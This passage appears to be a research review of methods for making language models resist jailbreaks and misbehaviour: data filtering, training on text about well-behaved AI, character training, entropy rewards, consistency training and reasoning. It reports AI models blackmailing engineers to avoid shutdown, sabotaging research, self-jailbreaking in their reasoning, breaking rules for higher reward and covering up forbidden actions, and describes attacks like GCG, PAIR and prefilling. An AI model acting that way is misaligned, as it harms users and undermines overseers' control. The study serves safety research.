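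The success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with the SafeLM experiments, where a model pretrained on only the safest text had a higher ASR than one trained on raw text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) even argue that developers should sometimes add harmful text.

They suspected that a model with little experience of toxic language represents toxicity poorly. In a small artificial experiment, they measured how far the direction that represents one feature in a network overlaps with the directions of others:

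E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

Each v is a unit vector, and a high E means that changing feature i will also disturb some other feature. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more than average, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap.

They then pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, and the team trained two models for each proportion. They tried several methods to make the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts from the ToxiGen benchmark.

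| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model, although only slightly so after supervised fine-tuning. About ten per cent 4chan data seemed to be the right amount, and the benefit of steering shrank beyond that.

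The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. In a test of the GCG attack on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, the attack success rate without steering was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so some attacks on it may have failed because its answers had become worse.

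### Knowledge and willingness

After attacking two SafeLM models, O'Brien and colleagues distinguished between precise facts and a general willingness to comply. This distinction could reconcile the results above. Technical facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can realistically keep a model from learning them. The team groups toxic language with willingness because neither requires precise knowledge.

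Much of the conflict comes from how each study measures success. The HarmBench classifier used for SafeLM counts clear examples of harmful behaviour, many of which need no rare knowledge, whereas WMDP-Bio counts correct answers. A model trained on polite text has never learned to refuse, while a filtered model may comply with a request for help with a biological weapon but lack the knowledge to give a useful answer.

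This is a reasonable explanation, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. No experiment has varied both kinds of filtering in the same models. Some dangerous requests also fall between the categories. Writing a convincing scam, for instance, takes some skill but little hard-to-find information.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge may not teach a model to refuse, and it might make refusals harder to teach later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the effect on later refusal training depends on how the filter works. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else.

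The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because abusive text consists mostly of words that a model has seen elsewhere. The approach also gives only coarse control, since the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

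### Larger models and imperfect labels

Rathi and Radford also provide the best evidence on scale. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. To match the largest model trained with whole documents removed, it would need about one thirtieth. By this measure, both methods became more effective as the models grew.

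The results for fine-tuning are more modest. Both token removal and document filtering were compared with RMU, an "unlearning" method that trains a finished model to produce random activations on the unwanted subject. To recover normal medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens against token removal as against RMU, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering. This advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking, although the subjects, model sizes and defences all differ.

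Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whichever defence they had. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from search results. Their largest experiments used models with 1.8 billion parameters, far smaller than those that could give serious help with a weapon.

No filter catches every dangerous example. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies good labelling at scale as the main difficulty. It instead favours confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. It cites experiments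 in which such methods still worked when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples.

### Filtering by AI companies

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

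The filtered model kept two thirds of its measured advantage, a much weaker result than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, at least on cloze questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost third. Surprisingly, the classifier that did best on synthetic test documents made filtering worse when they added it as a second check, and scores on the dangerous questions rose slightly. Accuracy on such a test set evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier will filter a web-scale dataset.

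Companies say much less about the models they release. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large developers "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers mention filtering, but that none explains exactly what it removed or how it checked the result.

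A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot had reason to worry about misuse. When British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

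Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the new model's weights. The company says it has reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than dangerous biology. It relies heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wants the model to have, and a good programmer can work out many attacks without having read about them. The facts in WMDP-Bio are harder to reconstruct from general knowledge.

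## Training on text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers, news about misbehaving chatbots and technical writing on how an AI might deceive its developers. This writing may influence how a model behaves as well as what it knows. A model that writes the words of an AI assistant has to predict what such an assistant would do, and it could learn that from these descriptions. If most of them show AI behaving badly, the model may behave badly too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers don't want.

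Text about well-behaved AI could improve a model's behaviour through the same process. The GPT-2 XL stories relied on a similar idea, but de Guzman never trained a comparison model without them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI.

### Choosing between two actions

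The team first created the test questions by giving Claude Opus 4.5 articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and having it write 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's. The misaligned action always offers a benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that would help an AI with almost any goal.

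For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing and explains why it rejected the alternative, and a similar number in which the AI does the wrong thing. The documents are news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. One model trained on the aligned documents and another on the misaligned ones. In each case, the documents made up about 1% of the training data. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalises.

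To score a base model, Tice and colleagues told it that it was an AI, described the scenario and asked it to pick option A or B. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Half of these reversed the order of the options, so a model that guessed would score 50%.

The table shows the scores. The last two columns are for the article questions after post-training, the first without a system prompt and the second with one describing the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

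| Text about AI in pretraining | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
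| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The aligned documents lowered the score from 45% to 9%. The drop was about as large on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right action for each scenario. But 45% is close to chance, so the ordinary model had little overall preference for either action, and the documents gave it a strong one. This is useful, but it's different from correcting a model that already had a strong tendency to misbehave.

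Removing text about AI also helped. But the filter dropped more than 9% of the pretraining data, including ordinary technical writing about machine learning, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil AI were the cause.

### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. Each dataset included tens of thousands of safety examples. The model trained on aligned documents still scored much better than the ordinary one, but without a system prompt its score worsened from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. Their documents are about an AI that might deceive people or seek power, whereas the post-training examples are mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic content.

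Surprisingly, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, where a model that had seen more toxic text was easier to make polite. But when the team added the misaligned documents only at the end of pretraining, the model still behaved worse than the ordinary one after post-training. The team did only one pretraining run per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

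Models didn't need to see the aligned documents early in training either. The "at the end" models trained on them only in a short extra stage of a billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. After post-training, they scored almost as well as the models that had seen ten times as many. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model. Average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

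It's less clear how much the method would add to a stronger model, because models trained in other ways can reach similar scores. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which are more capable open models of about the same size, scored 17.3% and 15.2% without a system prompt. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 scored 7.7%, slightly better than the model pretrained on aligned documents.

The base models trained on aligned documents had no direct RLHF or safety tuning, but the documents came from models such as GPT-5 Mini, which had been through post-training. The scores measure default behaviour. The tests did not use jailbreaks or optimised suffixes to push the model away from the aligned choice, and the model only had to name an action, not carry it out. Tice and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that alignment pretraining alone makes a system robustly safe.

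### Fine-tuning the aligned models

Further fine-tuning was the closest the study came to an attack. The team first trained the models on about 730 million tokens of harmless Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and scores stayed roughly where they had been after post-training. The model trained on aligned documents kept its lead, but the other models didn't get worse either, so this can't show that the documents made good behaviour harder to damage.

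Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice often start giving alarming answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this on their four main models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, and no kind of pretraining consistently helped. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked about ruling the world.

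The team also had disappointing results with fiction. They added stories to the last stage of base-model training. Some were classics rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and others featured a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Both sets did much worse than the aligned documents. The team suggests this was because most of the text in a story is plot and scenery, and because the aligned documents were more similar to the test.

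### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic has had more success with stories, using larger models and a more demanding test. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this out. Its tests, called honeypots, give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model has to decide what to do and act on it, which is better evidence than a choice between A and B.

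The first set of experiments began with Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model with RLHF and safety tuning, which misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act unethically in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

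The team then tried examples in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. These are much less like the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Three million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, which the test-like training had not improved in the same way.

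After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues changed the subject of the examples but left out this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than before any training. So the benefit depended on carefully written answers from a model that had gone through RLHF.

In other experiments, the team trained a base model on synthetic documents and then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chats. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator described how the AI kept calm or set limits. The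 team isn't sure whether this content mattered or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

These models started without safety tuning but had received some by the time they were tested, because the chats used to train them came from Anthropic's own post-training data. In a separate run with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This suggests that the documents are good preparation for safety tuning, which is how Anthropic uses them.

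The main results don't measure jailbreak resistance. A honeypot puts the model under pressure through a fixed story, but nobody keeps rewriting the prompt to make the model give in. Kutasov and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as a somewhat different problem. They think it makes sense to train directly against a specific jailbreak, but that training directly against the honeypots would hide a broader fault.

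### Evidence against broad generalisation

Training on synthetic documents doesn't always have the intended effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried training on false biology, which gave no benefit beyond that of filtering. The comparison with alignment pretraining is unusually close in one way, because the ordinary model in Tice's study began as the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. But replacing true technical facts with false ones is probably harder than alignment pretraining's aim of giving a model a preference about AI behaviour when it hardly had one, so the failure is more a reason for caution about synthetic documents than a contradiction of Tice's results.

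A more direct challenge comes from inside Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

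The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of alignment training generalised badly, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Their better methods generalised to several tests unlike the training data. That is progress, but attackers choose jailbreaks because they put the model in situations its training didn't prepare it for.

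### Characters under attack

A few researchers have trained a character into a model and then tried to make the model break character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 characters, including a poetic one, a loving one and a malicious one, to three small open chat models that had already been through post-training. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements of its traits and used DPO to make the model prefer answers in character over its usual ones. They then fine-tuned the model on descriptions it wrote of itself and conversations it held with itself.

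To test whether the models would drop their characters, the researchers added instructions such as a request that the model stop role-playing and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted the character from the model's answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while models trained on a character kept it better on average. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued it when the user asked for more. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on the self-descriptions and conversations raised the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

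This is good evidence that training can make a model's way of speaking hard to change, but it doesn't show how the model would handle harmful requests. The classifier recognised style and personality, and a model can stay poetic while explaining something dangerous. The method also worked on the malicious character, much as de Guzman's method could give GPT-2 XL a fear of ice cream, so the safety of a durable character depends on the values it includes.

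The experiments by Dietz and colleagues are closer to a jailbreak test. They trained a second, "honest" persona to review what the main model had written. It kept flagging harmful answers when the attacker focused on the main model, but gave way after about four attempts on average when the attacker targeted it directly. A simple change to its instructions made it more robust in one of the models.

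Minder and colleagues did run jailbreaks on their models pretrained with first-person comments about values, but starting the comments early gave no advantage.

### From good behaviour to jailbreak resistance

There is a plausible argument that these methods should help against jailbreaks anyway. Training on text about good AI would give the model a good character, and a model with a good character wouldn't help someone do harm. If the model learned that character deeply enough, a jailbreak shouldn't displace it.

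There is fairly strong evidence, especially from the honeypots, that such text changes behaviour, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models may not have learned anything as broad as a character. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a standard personality test and found that training on the aligned documents lowered the scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness. They think the effect of their documents may be quite narrow.

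Generalizing from restraining an AI's own ambitions to refusing other people's harmful requests is a bigger step. An AI can refuse to deceive its developers or resist shutdown and still help a user write malware, since the well-behaved AIs in these documents are also helpful and defer to humans. An attacker might even exploit that deference. The small rise in misalignment after post-training on harmful requests suggests that the two kinds of safety are partly separate. But emergent misalignment shows that training on bad advice to users can make a model express broader malice, so the two must have something in common. Testing whether the training carries over to harmful requests would be easy, because the models are public and a set of such requests, such as HEx-PHI, is enough to start with.

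The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the good character would still be in control during an attack. Tice and colleagues say they are changing the behaviour a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona, but a role-play jailbreak works by changing the persona. Kutasov and colleagues found a version of this problem in a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved considerably more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If a new name can weaken the effect of the training, a prompt written to replace the whole character could weaken it further.

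Prefilling is a problem for the same reason. Once an answer begins with harmful instructions, the model is continuing text by an assistant that has already misbehaved, and it may treat what it learned about good AIs as describing a different assistant. The second test by Maiya and colleagues offers some hope, since their models returned to character after an out-of-character reply. But that reply was bland rather than harmful, and it was already finished, whereas a prefilled model would have to change course partway through an answer.

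A better default might add little jailbreak robustness by itself, according to a rough estimate from the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. Suppose, very crudely, that the misalignment score is α, the weight of the bad component in their mixture. Reducing the score from 44.7% to 9.2% adds ln(44.7/9.2), or about 1.6, to the ln(1/α) term in their formula for the length of the attacker's prompt. At a typical value of β = 10, this lengthens the prompt by about a sixth of a sentence.

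## Rewards without human labels, and training with no safety content

Other methods change only the training stages after pretraining. Some use no human labels, and others use data with no safety content. Most of the experiments start from a model that already refuses harmful requests, so a good result doesn't necessarily show that a model can do without safety tuning. It would show this only if the method created resistance, meaning that it gave the model refusals it didn't have before. A method can also amplify resistance, by making existing refusals work against more attacks, or preserve it, if those refusals survive training for some other purpose.

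### A reward for confident answers

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found that chat models predict their words with higher confidence when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Their training method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), is based on this difference and uses no human labels, reward model or example answers.

SIRL measures certainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many. At position t in an answer, the entropy is

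Hₜ = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The reward for an answer of T tokens is the average entropy with a minus sign in front:

r = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

For each prompt, the model writes four answers. SIRL scores each answer by subtracting the average of the four rewards from that answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

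For example, under jailbreak attacks the average entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.48 for safe answers and 1.16 for harmful ones. Suppose the model writes three typical refusals and one typical harmful answer. The average reward is −0.65, so each refusal scores about +0.58 and the harmful answer −1.73. The model learns to refuse more often, although the formula has no term for harm.

If all four answers comply, however, SIRL rewards the most confident harmful answer, because there is no refusal to strengthen. The method therefore needs a model that already refuses sometimes, and Shen and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They call these models "aligned" and attribute the entropy gap to earlier safety training, which repeatedly trains a model to give a small set of refusals until they become very predictable.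 The prompts had no labels, but they came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training.

The team trained each model for 30 steps of 512 prompts, or about 15,000 prompts. They then tested it on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, disguised with 20 jailbreak methods. The models' average defence rates rose from 82.8–95.6% to 98.7–100%. DPO, which needs labels, reached 96.0–98.2%.

The team had prepared those attacks using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reused them on the other models. In a harder test, they optimised three attacks against each model separately: GCG, PAIR (in which another model rewrites the request after each failure) and random search (which tries random changes to the prompt and keeps those that help). The table shows the defence rates before and after SIRL.

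| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 100% | 78% → 100% | 16% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% → 100% | 77% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% → 97% | 70% → 91% | 21% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% → 94% | 75% → 89% | 17% → 89% |

These are impressive results for so little training. Shen and colleagues say in their abstract that defence rates stay above 89%, including against adaptive attacks, but random search still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 29% of the time. They also didn't test prefilling or fine-tuning attacks, which would better show whether the stronger refusals are still shallow.

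The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the answers are judged. When a script looked for refusal phrases, the average defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37% to 91%. When Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers, the rate rose from 95% to 98%. Part of the difference may come from the reward, since the most predictable refusals are the stock phrases that such a script looks for.

The reward signal does seem to matter. Random rewards left the defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged, and rewarding high entropy lowered it from 84.3% to 72.1%. Training for longer than 30 steps made models more likely to refuse harmless questions. The benchmarks of general ability included no harmless requests that sound harmful, so it's hard to tell how often the models over-refused at 30 steps.

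SIRL amplifies existing resistance, but the experiments give no evidence that it can create resistance. An interesting test would be to apply it to a base model such as LLaMA 1 7B, which refuses some harmful requests without any safety tuning. SIRL might strengthen those refusals, but it might also teach the model to repeat itself, because repetitive text has very low entropy.

### Answering a disguised request like the plain one

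A model that complies with a jailbreak will often refuse the same request when it is stated plainly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using the plain request to produce training data for the disguised one.

In Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), the model first answers the plain request. The team then fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the disguised request. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations instead. It minimises the average of

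‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Here h is the activation in the model under training and h₀ the activation in the original model.

The training data consisted of harmful HarmBench requests in various disguises. The team kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Every BCT example therefore pairs a harmful request with a refusal that the model wrote itself. This supervised fine-tuning needs no human preferences, but it is clearly safety tuning.

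All five starting models came from Google and already refused many plain requests. For each model, the table shows the ASR on ClearHarm's harmful requests, which the team combined with jailbreaks, and the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | ASR: original | ASR: BCT | ASR: ACT | Harmless answered: original | Harmless answered: BCT | Harmless answered: ACT |
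|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT greatly reduced the attack success rate for every model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to the training data to fix this, which seems likely because the BCT data contained only refusals. ACT caused less over-refusal but gave much weaker protection, especially in the newer models.

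It isn't clear that a model needs to write its own refusals. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on answers from the older Gemma 2 cut its ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% with BCT, although it answered only 81.9% of the harmless requests. The test jailbreaks were also fixed in advance rather than optimised against the finished models, and some were of kinds used in training.

Irpan and colleagues' consistency training makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks by extending its refusals to prompts where they had failed. They say the method doesn't teach new good behaviour. If a model complied with the plain request, the training would teach it to comply with the disguised one too.

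### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. The researchers varied only how much the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks.

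Longer reasoning protected models best on tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a planted message that pushed it towards a wrong result. In another, it had to answer a question using a website that contained hostile instructions. In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

Longer reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. It helped against a standard collection of 35 jailbreaks. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels barely differed. An automated attacker that could freely rewrite the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level.

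Zaremba and colleagues attribute the automated attacker's success to a mismatch between the benchmark's grader and OpenAI's policies. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, and the model then gave general information that the policies allowed. This explanation is fair for some of the examples, but it also means that more reasoning can't help when the rule itself is unclear.

For harmful requests, the team relied on what the models had learned about OpenAI's policies in safety training. Extra reasoning amplified the effect of that training by giving a model more opportunity to apply the policies to an unfamiliar prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether extra reasoning would help a model that never learned such policies.

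*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the starting model matters. The team attacked models that accept images by slightly altering the input images. One reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, gained little from longer reasoning at first, but gained considerably after the team trained its image encoder to withstand such changes. They conclude that extra computation mostly benefits models that already have some robustness. The attacks caused wrong descriptions of images, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

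Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the intermediate steps stay hidden. When attackers had access to the steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so this defence suits models that a company hosts and controls.

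### Training on maths and code

Training a model to reason can make it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that various developers had trained to reason about harmless maths, science or code problems. After that training, the models' ASR on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95%, even though the requests contained no jailbreak.

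The model invented an excuse for the user in its reasoning before about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. For example, it reasoned that a request about stealing credit card details might come from a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also recognised in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

To test whether the excuses had any effect, the researchers paused one model, s1.1-7B, after an excuse and regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse. The excuses had strengthened an internal signal associated with compliance and weakened one associated with harm. The replacement sentences changed neither signal much. When they strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

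A few safety examples were enough to repair the damage, as with the damage that Guo and colleagues studied. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 used to train s1.1-7B, and the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. Those 50 examples are explicit safety tuning, so the result is a good argument for keeping a little of it.

Most of the models in that study had learned from written examples of reasoning. By contrast, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on maths and code maintained or improved the safety of Qwen2.5 models while making them better at reasoning.

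They also give a theoretical reason. Let g be the chance that a particular line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and s the chance that it leads to a safe one. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of that line of reasoning by a weight

w = exp(g / β)

and rescales the results to add up to one. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The average change in safety is then

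Cov(s, w) / E(w)

where the covariance and the average both refer to the original model. If lines of reasoning that get the right answer are no more or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This is a theorem about preserving resistance, since a model with none would end up with none.

The proof's weak point is that it treats every prompt separately. In practice, training rewards answers to maths problems, and what the model learns from them can change how it responds to harmful requests. A habit of always working towards an answer could improve maths scores while weakening refusals. Yong and Bach observed self-jailbreaking in two model families, UniReason and Nemotron, that they describe as trained only with reinforcement learning.

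The two studies used different models and training data, so it's hard to say why they disagree. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on GSM8K and stopped early, which may have changed the models less. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't controlled either, because the supervised models came from other groups and had different training data. One was s1.1-32B, from the same family that Yong and Bach studied in detail.

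Their tests also used direct harmful instructions, so they measured ordinary refusals more than jailbreak resistance. Some of the training runs started from base models, and these are the closest here to a test of whether verifiable rewards can create resistance. But keeping a base model as safe as it was before training is a much weaker result than preserving a chat model's refusals.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Xinjie Shen (2026) studied what happens when unsafe behaviour earns a higher reward. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent on tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on the use of an outside service. In some tasks, breaking a rule earned more than any way of following it. When these made up a quarter of the training tasks, the agent broke the rules for a higher reward in 97.9% of its attempts at one kind of task after 128 updates. In terms of Cho and colleagues' theorem, the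 covariance between safety and success was negative.

Xinjie Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule. On 32 new tasks, this agent completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for an agent trained without the penalty. A program checked for violations, so the training needed no human labels, but the penalty is an explicit safety signal. The experiment tested whether agents follow rules and included no jailbreaks. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that an objective reward is safe.

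### Different objectives on harmless data

The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, might affect how well refusals survive training. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives by fine-tuning instruction-tuned models with LoRA on data about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then testing them with five fixed jailbreak prompts.

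Two of the objectives were plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The others were:

- ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for good answers over bad ones.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which uses control tokens much as Korbak and colleagues did in pretraining.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds an open request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model connects such behaviour with being asked for it.
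- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions.

With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). But at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO left Llama-3.1-8B most vulnerable, and ORPO left it least vulnerable. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, ORPO gave an ASR of 8.7% and a maths accuracy of 60.0%. Inoculation prompting looks like the better compromise, with an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%.

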